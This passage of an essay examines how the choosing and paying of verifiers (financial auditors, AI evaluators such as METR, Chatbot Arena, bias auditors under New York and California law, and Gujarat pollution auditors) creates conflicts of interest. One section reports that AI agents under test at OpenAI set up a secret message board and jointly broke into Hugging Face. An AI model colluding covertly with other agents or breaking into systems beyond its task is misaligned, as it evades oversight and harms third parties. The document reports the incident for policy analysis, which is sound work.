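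Customers can also refuse weak reports. According to KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025), audit firms increasingly decline to rely on SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to financial reporting, because of their poor quality. KPMG also sells these reports, so it gains if customers reject cheaper ones. Still, a supplier has much less reason to buy a signature that its customers won't accept.

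## How AI evaluators are chosen and paid, and what new laws require

Delve's clients paid for their audits, but METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, takes no money from the companies it assesses. According to METR, most of its funding comes from donations, it refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

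METR is therefore a good case for studying which conflicts remain when nobody pays a fee. It still needs AI companies to give it access, and they can refuse next time.

### What donations can't buy

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid no fee but gave the investigators free credits for its models. They used about $400,000 worth because they needed AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

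The credits are probably the smallest threat to METR's independence. They come to less than 0.6% of the $71 million, so METR could have bought them. But Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Paying for the credits wouldn't have solved that problem, because a related model may miss the same things.

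METR depended on OpenAI for access to the transcripts, which only OpenAI had. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry could cover, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version.

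The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after METR had noted gaps in the first set. Repeat invitations can be a source of bias, but they also made this report better.

METR is unusually frank about the pressure. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions, which were unflattering. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the secret message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. The pressure may affect an evaluator's wording more than its main findings, but readers who see only the final version can't tell.

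| What the company can withhold | Could donors replace it? | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Yes | Takes none |
| Computing credits | Mostly | Used about $400,000 worth in the OpenAI inquiry |
| Private models and records | No | Needs them for its most detailed work |
| The next invitation | No | Published at least eight reports on Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026 |

In the earlier example of fee dependence, no client could safely make up more than about 9% of an auditor's business. Four companies took part in METR's assessment of the industry in early 2026. If access to each company is equally valuable, each accounts for 25% of the total value of that access.

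But METR has one advantage over a commercial auditor. Its donors have no obvious reason to want favorable results, so they could well stop giving if METR were caught hiding a company's faults. A commercial auditor caught doing the same may keep its other clients, because they also want favorable results.

### A company that leaves quietly

In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could not veto the final report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit some of its reports for approval. But any company could withdraw without public notice before it had approved the release of its private information.

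None of the four named companies used this option, but readers can't know whether a fifth company left because it expected a bad result, since the published report would have looked the same. This resembles a sponsor never publishing a drug trial, except that here the evaluator agreed to the arrangement in advance.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. That is a decent reason to cut them, but it is harder to know whether METR would have been as quick to cut flattering claims with equally weak support. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though a customer or regulator may want those comparisons.

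### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR went deeper at Anthropic, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff between August and October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

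METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is plausible, because the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which competitors would want. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

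METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that material was redacted and roughly what it contained. They wouldn't learn even that much from a silent withdrawal, so it would be misleading to treat the two as equivalent.

On the same day, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of the August report said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central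 estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, in effect telling the public that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

An earlier criticism came in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. Anthropic kept inviting METR, and in October it announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. This is evidence against the idea that a company will drop any evaluator who criticises it, but it comes from one company and concerns disputes over reasoning and wording. Nobody has yet seen what happens to an evaluator's access after the evaluator finds that a valuable model is too dangerous to release.

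Two other details in Bot Mutiny's account are less reassuring. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic didn't suppress a finding, but a company that can drop a topic halfway through can avoid an unfavorable finding without having to suppress it. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

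Anthropic decides which evaluators to invite. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition. Whether it meets the operational one depends on what counts as dependence, since it couldn't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation. Accenture presumably charges for its time. It has many other clients, but as with its Facebook contracts, the people who run a large account may be keen to keep it.

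### Many private tests, one public score

The closest thing to verifier shopping that researchers have documented in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena uses millions of these votes to score the models, much as chess ratings use game results to score players. Developers care about the scores because customers, investors and journalists look at them.

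*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and make only one public. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard the paper studied, so they had an interest in the result too.

A model's Arena score can be too high even though visitors aren't biased toward Meta and don't know whose model they are judging. If 3,000 visitors compare a model with equally good opponents, luck alone typically moves its score by about 6 points. If a company submits 27 identical copies of that model, the highest-scoring copy will score about 13 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, and the scores differed by 17 points.

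Arena replied that it publishes scores only for models that developers release, and that new votes keep coming in after the release. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, because if the lucky copy in the example collects another 27,000 votes, its error shrinks from 13 points to a little over 1. Arena also argued that any developer may submit models for testing, and that it isn't unfair to one developer if another chooses to test more versions.

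But Meta's 27 versions weren't identical, and by testing different versions a company can also learn which style Arena's visitors like, such as longer or more cheerful answers. New votes won't correct for that, because the visitors do prefer that style. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, but the version people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena said Meta's interpretation of its policy was not what it expected from developers, and it updated the policy.

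Singh and colleagues also found that access to Arena's data was uneven. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. That seems right, though the data probably helps at least a little.

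Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit the number of versions tested privately and to stop developers from withdrawing scores. Arena rejected the idea of publishing scores for unreleased models because the public can't try those models. Arena could instead publish how many versions each developer tested, so readers could judge how hard the developer had searched for a high score without seeing details of the failed versions.

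Arena started as an academic project and is now a company. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers, and by the end of that year annualised revenue from these sales was about $30 million. The buyers are largely the same firms whose models appear on its leaderboard. Visitors' votes limit how far Arena could favour a client, but Arena still decides which models to show, how often to show them and which votes to exclude.

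### An audit the employer can decide it doesn't need

New York City was early to require AI audits by law. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with certain software to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8.

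The employer or the software vendor arranges the audit and may pay for it. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor beyond the fee. The audit has no pass mark, so an employer may publish a very poor ratio and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Because the audit has no pass mark, an employer has less reason to look for a lenient auditor. It is easier to avoid the audit altogether. The law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists a person's decision, and the employer first judges whether its own software does so. An employer that claims its recruiters only glance at the score may conclude that it needs no audit.

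Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers may not have used such software, may have decided that the law didn't cover it, or may have broken the law. The researchers could not tell these cases apart from outside, so they could not calculate a rate of compliance. An employer that commissioned an audit, disliked the result and stopped using the software would also have nothing on its website.

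The city's enforcement didn't help much. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Rules about an auditor's independence have no effect if no audit takes place, so an audit law needs someone other than the assessed party to decide who must be audited.

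### California's rules on payment

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Under the text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

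The ban on contingent fees would rule out a bonus for a pass, or a fee owed only if the client likes the result, but it doesn't cover a vendor's unwritten habits. Suppose a vendor pays an IVO a flat $200,000 a year and is known to have replaced its last IVO after an unfavorable report. The contract doesn't tie payment to the result, but the IVO knows that an unfavorable report would probably lose it next year's fee.

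"Reasonable market rates" may help by ruling out prices well above the market, which could be bribes, and prices well below it, which might be too low to pay for real work, as with Delve's $6,000 package. But if most of the market consists of cheap, superficial checks, the market rate will be low too.

SB 813 also requires the agency to consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed party's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and must consider conflicts that impair independence as one of the grounds. It could use these powers to limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one client, or to favour payment from a common fund, although the law itself does neither.

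Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The report doesn't have to include how many systems the IVO assessed, how many failed or which clients left before their assessments ended, so an IVO could pass every system without disclosing it.

Using an IVO is voluntary under SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a voluntary, flexible framework. Developers still have a reason to use an IVO, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. Some developers will want an honest assessment. A developer that mainly wants something to show a court has the usual reason to prefer a lenient IVO, and SB 813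 lets developers choose which IVO to use.

Keeping audits voluntary has some merit while the methods are immature. If the state required them now, it might create a large market for reports that nobody reads. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the law as a first step toward a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

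### Registered auditors and yearly audits

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors more strictly. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). In SB 813, a covered audit is a check of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. If the term has the same meaning in AB 1405, a $49 review of a chatbot's reply would not require registration, and neither would most of METR's work.

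A registered auditor must not take on an audit if it has an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A large client could be such a relationship, but the summary gives no threshold for the share of an auditor's income. Auditors also may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill would have banned them from accepting a job there for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor who hopes for a later job offer can be lenient during the audit without negotiating anything.

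AB 1405 does more than SB 813 to help people who notice misconduct. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor to the state, and the auditor may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. Experience in drug testing suggests that these provisions could be valuable, since an insider exposed Cetero when its clients had not. But the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, so that company's customers may still never see an unfavorable report.

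Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers of the most advanced AI to get an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer covered by the law can't avoid an unwelcome result by skipping the audit, as California allows. Yearly audits also create steady income that an auditor may be afraid to lose, especially since few developers are large enough to be covered.

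### What a stricter standard would add

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose several rules that these laws lack. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms designed to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Some of the co-authors work for METR, AIUC and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they know the pressures well, but their employers would also gain from a larger market for audits.

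| | New York City's Local Law 144 | California's SB 813 | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Employer or vendor | Assessed party | Standard terms to prevent shopping |
| Payment | Employer or vendor may pay | Assessed party may pay, but not by result | Disclosure now, other payment models to be explored |
| Repeat business | No limit | No fixed limit | Cooling-off periods for people who change jobs |
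| Unfavourable result | Published if the employer keeps using the software | No duty to publish | Summary or redacted version may be published, full report to the board and sometimes a regulator |

Standard contract terms could do much to prevent companies from suppressing results. They could require an auditor to announce each engagement when it starts, so that outsiders would notice if no report followed. They could also bar a company from dropping part of an audit midway unless the auditor disclosed the change. METR has already negotiated similar terms for redactions, company by company. An auditor with less money and a weaker reputation might not get the same terms unless every auditor insisted on them.

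Payment is the least developed part of the proposal. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternative ways to pay auditors, and they recommend a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. This body could punish an auditor after discovering a bad audit, but the company would still choose the next year's auditor unless the body did so instead.

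## Tests of random assignment and pooled payment

If verifiers are chosen by lot and paid from a common fund, the assessed party can't hire a lenient one or reward one for leniency. Governments have rarely tried either measure. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the most informative attempt, in which the researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change how factories got their yearly environmental audits.

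### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and report to both the plant and the regulator.

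The court also added safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

On paper, this system was stricter than most of the rules lawmakers now plan for AI auditors, but it didn't work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements at that price. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. The plants then went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed up on them.

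Several of the most reputable auditors had already scaled back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit, according to a longer report on the trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). The lemons model predicts this outcome when buyers don't reward careful work.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them in textiles. In 2009 and 2010, 233 plants chosen at random got a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

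Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use. More audit firms volunteered than the trial needed, and each received plants in proportion to its number of certified teams. Every auditor got a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit from a central pool. The researchers had raised this money themselves, so the trial can't show whether plants would have paid into such a pool.

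Staff from independent engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

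Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an invented figure would attract little attention.

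Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who only wanted to please the client would have had no reason to overstate its pollution. More likely, these auditors never measured anything and wrote down a safe number, which would make this rubber-stamping as well as favouritism.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings reported just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
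| Particle readings actually in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but didn't disappear. Auditors under the new system still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

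Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported 18 percentage points fewer readings within the limit at the plants randomly assigned to them. This suggests that the new system's results were not simply due to better auditors volunteering for it. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports with back-checks, the result pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

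### Cleaner plants, and what it cost

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old one. Most of the reduction came from cleaner wastewater. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which falls to about 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

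The share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator responded with closure notices or power cuts to over 70% of readings more than ten times the limit, but to less than 10% of readings under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed a plant's behaviour only where someone was likely to act on them. Certificates for AI agents have no such regulator to enforce them, so making them more accurate might do less to improve the agents unless customers refuse the ones that fail.

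The new system didn't make more plants submit to an audit. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no report, usually claiming that the rule didn't cover them. Employers in New York City can similarly decide that they don't need a bias audit.

Doing the audits properly cost about $400 more per plant each year, and back-checks cost another $180. Duflo and colleagues estimate total costs of about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and benefits of $7,300. The benefit estimate is very rough because it values the reduction in pollution at the rates that China and Colombia charge polluters, which may be wrong for Gujarat.

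### Which change did the work?

The trial had too few plants to test each change separately, so its results don't show how much of the 80% came from the lottery, the fee, the back-checks or the bonus.

Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have worked without the lottery, since audit firms that had recently been back-checked at one plant reported more accurately even at plants that still chose and paid them.

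But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts need one another, and I think their reasoning is more useful than the clues.

A lottery alone would leave fees too low to pay for real measurements. An auditor who got a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the difference or return some of it to the plant. And if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, even with some back-checks. A government that copied only the common pool shouldn't expect anything like an 80% fall in false reports.

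The trial also lasted only two years. Given longer, plants or auditors might have learned to bribe the back-checkers.

### Choosing and paying in the laboratory

Experiments can test separately the changes that the Gujarat trial combined. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor. Auditors compromised their independence less often when investors had that power. This supports letting the party that relies on an audit choose the auditor, at least when that party wants the truth. Life insurers that benefit from inflated bond ratings might not choose a rating agency any better than the issuer would.

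A newer experiment, Pensamiento and Valdés's *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separates choosing an auditor from paying one. Participants played either firms or auditors. The auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm treated people responsibly, then reported the firm as good or bad. The auditor's fee was always 60 tokens. In one version the firm chose and paid the auditor, in another it paid an auditor matched with it at random, and in a third it neither chose nor paid the auditor.

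In the experiment, auditors were more lenient when the firm both chose and paid them, but not when it only paid them. In a second study, when the evidence suggested a firm was bad, auditors still reported it as good 42% of the time if the firm had chosen and paid them. The figure was 20% if the firm had only paid them and 21% if it had done neither, according to the online appendix by Pensamiento and Valdés. Across both good and bad evidence, the differences in that study were too small to be statistically significant on their own.

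Firms also learned to pick lenient auditors. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time were picked by the firm with first choice in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors.

The chosen auditors rated the firm's chances of being good about the same as other auditors did. They apparently reported it as good to return a favour, not because they had convinced themselves it was. This differs from the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described, so both effects may exist.

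If this result holds outside the laboratory, a vendor could keep paying for its own assessment as long as someone else chose the assessor. That would be much easier to arrange than a common fund. But the participants were mostly about 20 years old, and they were given the evidence, so they had no opportunity to skip the checking. The amount paid would also still matter, since the plants' payments in Gujarat were too low to cover the work.

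### US home appraisals after 2009

Before a US bank lends money for a house, an appraiser estimates what the house is worth. If the estimate is below the agreed price, the sale may collapse, so the buyer, the seller and their agents all want the estimate to be high enough. A lender that plans to sell the loan may want the same. In one study of loans from 1993, only 5% of appraisals were below the agreed price.

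In May 2009, a new code of conduct took effect for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed about 70% of new US mortgages that year. The code barred a lender's loan sales staff from involvement in the appraisal and banned anyone with an interest in the loan from influencing the result. Lenders could still choose the appraiser through other staff, and appraisers were not assigned at random, so this was a much milder remedy than the one in Gujarat.

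Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct*, compared loans covered by the code with other loans, before and after it took effect. Appraisals below the agreed price became at least 2.1 percentage points more common among covered loans, relative to the others. Loan refusals because the house wasn't worth enough rose by 1.2 points; the rate among loans outside the code was 5.6%. Valuations were still too high on average.

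Appraisers have no sale price to aim for in a refinancing, but the code seems to have helped there too. Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao (*Can Regulation De-bias Appraisers?*, 2014) found that the code reduced inflated valuations by 16% at large lenders, compared with small lenders and a placebo group. Agarwal, Song and Yao found fewer appraisals at or above the agreed price after new rules broke up long relationships between lenders and appraisers.

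A lower appraisal isn't necessarily more accurate. House prices were falling at the time. Many lenders also responded to the code by letting appraisal management companies choose appraisers. These companies usually paid appraisers less and sometimes sent people who didn't know the area. Ding and Nakamura think the code may have worsened the fall in house prices by making mortgages harder to get.

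These companies were not always neutral either. Before the code, the lender Washington Mutual pressed one of them, eAppraiseIT, for high valuations, and eAppraiseIT drew up a list of "proven" appraisers whom the lender accepted. An intermediary that the client can fire has much the same conflict of interest as the verifier it replaces.

### South Korea assigns company auditors

South Korea has assigned auditors for ordinary company accounts. After a very large accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding, it passed a law in 2017 under which listed companies, and some large private ones, can choose their own auditor for six years and must then accept the financial regulator's choice for the next three. The first assigned audits under this law covered accounts for 2020.

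The regulator ranks companies by size and scores audit firms mainly on the number and experience of their accountants, rather than using a lottery. An audit firm's score falls as it receives clients, which spreads the work according to capacity.

Korea was already assigning auditors to some companies long before this law, often because the companies were in trouble. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, found that Korean companies with assigned auditors in the 1990s made less use of discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can adjust to make profits look better. This is encouraging, but a company singled out by the regulator may behave more cautiously whoever audits it.

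Under the newer scheme, the company still pays, and it negotiates the fee with an auditor it can't refuse. Companies have complained of steep fees and of auditors who didn't understand their business. The Gujarat trial avoided steep fees by fixing the price in advance.

The regulator has since made concessions. In 2023 it kept the six-plus-three-year cycle but reduced the other grounds for assigning an auditor. In 2024 it announced that companies with strong oversight of their audits could put off assignment for three years. The deferral rewards strong oversight, but it also gives companies a reason to look well governed on paper.

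### Why the US never assigned credit raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped banks from choosing who first rated their structured debt. A board made up mostly of investors would have assigned a rating agency to each deal. The bank would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others.

The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, postponed the decision by telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the problem and then introduce Franken's system unless it found a better one. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never set up the board. It relied instead on other measures, including a rule that lets rival agencies see the information given to the agency the bank has hired, so they can publish their own ratings.

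So the amendment failed without anyone testing it. Opponents had several objections, and they apply to AI as well.

One concern was that a board might assign a complicated deal to an agency that had never rated anything like it. Limiting each random draw to qualified agencies would help, but someone would then have to decide which agencies are qualified.

Another objection was that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work has little reason to improve. This seems right for a plain lottery. The board could have given more work to agencies whose ratings proved accurate, although it would have had to wait years for enough defaults to judge their accuracy. In Gujarat, auditors competed for the accuracy bonus instead of for clients, and the back-checks measured their accuracy within weeks.

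The third objection was that banks and agencies would try to influence the board. Giving one body the choice of agency creates a single target, and a captured board could do more damage than one lenient agency. Investors might also treat an assigned rating as having the government's approval. A lottery under published rules gives the board less room to favor particular agencies than case-by-case choice, but the board would still control which agencies enter the draw.

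### A common fund for AI auditors

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a common fund to pay IVOs. AI companies would have to pay fees in advance, scaled to the work their systems required. A fund administrator, independent of both the companies and the IVOs, would choose the IVO for each assessment and pay it. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could block this work.

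An IVO would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, such as collecting the data and delivering the final assessment. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, which would avoid the problem with Medicare's contractors. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it would have trouble punishing an IVO for them.

Under the proposal, IVOs would bid by submitting a plan for the assessment instead of being chosen by lottery. A committee would reject inadequate plans and compare the costs of the rest, then use rotation or competitive selection if several IVOs qualified. Comparing plans should help the committee choose IVOs with the right expertise, but it gives the committee more discretion than a lottery would. Comparing costs could also bring back some of the pressure that made audits in Gujarat so cheap. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this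 by requiring the committee to consider quality reviews and not to rely only on price.

There is better precedent for collecting the money than for assigning the verifiers. For example, US public companies must help pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose their own auditors. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is funded through a trust that Meta can't take money back from, but the board depends on Meta to add more.

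The fund would also need a new law, because SB 813 makes using an IVO voluntary. If companies could avoid the fund by skipping the assessment, those with the most to hide would probably skip it.

### How a lottery could work

Suppose a vendor needs an assessment of an AI agent that handles insurance claims, and six IVOs are qualified to do it. One has sold the vendor consulting services and another is negotiating a merger with it, so the administrator excludes both. The other four have ten available teams between them.

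| IVO | Free teams | Chance of selection | Chance if IVO A's weight is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40% | 25% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 37.5% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| D | 1 | 10% | 12.5% |

The administrator estimates that a careful assessment takes 500 hours and sets the fee at $100,000. The vendor pays before the draw and doesn't get the money back if it withdraws. It then has ten days to object, but only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Testing starts after that, and the vendor can't replace the IVO once it has begun.

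This removes most of the fee dependence, because IVO A has a 40% chance of assessing the same vendor next year whatever it reports. It could still hope for a bribe or other work from the vendor, so the administrator would have to ban side contracts.

The last column shows one way to reward quality. If back-checks showed that A had missed serious faults, the administrator could halve A's weight, and the others would get more of the work. The weights should count only qualified staff, or an IVO could improve its chances of being assigned work by hiring unqualified people.

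The rule must also cover repeat attempts, because otherwise a vendor could still shop for an IVO by withdrawing and drawing another. A vendor that fixes its agent after a failure should return to the same IVO or give the new one the earlier report. The administrator should record every assessment that a vendor abandons.

### Small panels, secrets and specialists

Random assignment requires enough eligible candidates, but the few companies that make the most advanced models are likely to have dealings with many of the people qualified to assess them. If each IVO independently has a 50% chance of a disqualifying conflict, a panel of six will have at most one eligible candidate about 11% of the time, and a panel of three will 50% of the time. The administrator would then have to relax the conflict rules, wait, or accept the only candidate left, if there is one.

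Secrecy shrinks the panel further, because a developer can reasonably insist that anyone who handles an unreleased model has strong security. It also lets the developer resist by delaying access to records that only it holds. An IVO chosen by lot still needs those records, and a fixed fee won't cover months of waiting for them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an IVO should be able to report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. Such a rule would give more leverage to METR, which depends on invitations.

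Specialist knowledge is a reason to draw assignments less often. Suppose an IVO needs 200 hours to learn how a developer's systems work and 400 hours for each yearly assessment. A new draw every year takes 600 hours a year, while a three-year assignment averages about 467. Duflo and colleagues likewise suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books. But longer assignments give the IVO and the developer more time to become friendly, which tenure limits are meant to prevent.

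None of these problems is serious for a $49 document review. Thousands of people could do the work with little background, and a website could assign them at random for almost nothing. But a vendor that chooses the website can look for a lenient website instead of a lenient reviewer. Random assignment would help only if the vendor's customer chose the website, or if one website served so many customers that no single vendor could influence its standards.

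## Tests of rotation

Under rotation, the assessed party still chooses and pays its verifier but has to change verifiers after a set number of years. This is much easier to introduce than a lottery or a common fund. Many countries require rotation for company audits, so there is plenty of evidence, but the findings are mixed.

### What a time limit should change

An auditor who has accepted the same odd explanation from a finance director for six years probably likes the finance director, and objecting now would mean admitting six years of mistakes. Limiting how long an auditor can serve a client brings in someone with neither problem. It also caps the fees an auditor can lose by upsetting the client.

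Countries can require companies to rotate the audit firm or only the partner, the senior accountant in charge of the audit. A new partner from the same firm has no friendship with the finance director to protect, but the firm still wants next year's fee. A new firm has no history with the client, but it knows much less about the client's books.

A term limit reduces the value of some clients more than others. Suppose all clients bring the same yearly profit and audit firms must leave after nine years. A client in its first year is worth eight more years of profit, and a client in its ninth year is worth nothing more. If the auditor's clients are spread evenly across the nine years, the average client is worth four more years. In the earlier example of fee dependence, honesty was cheaper for an auditor with more than ten other clients. Here the auditor needs more than 20 other clients if the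 problem is at a new client, but only one if the client is in its last year. We might therefore expect auditors to become stricter toward the end of a term.

### Italy's nine-year limit

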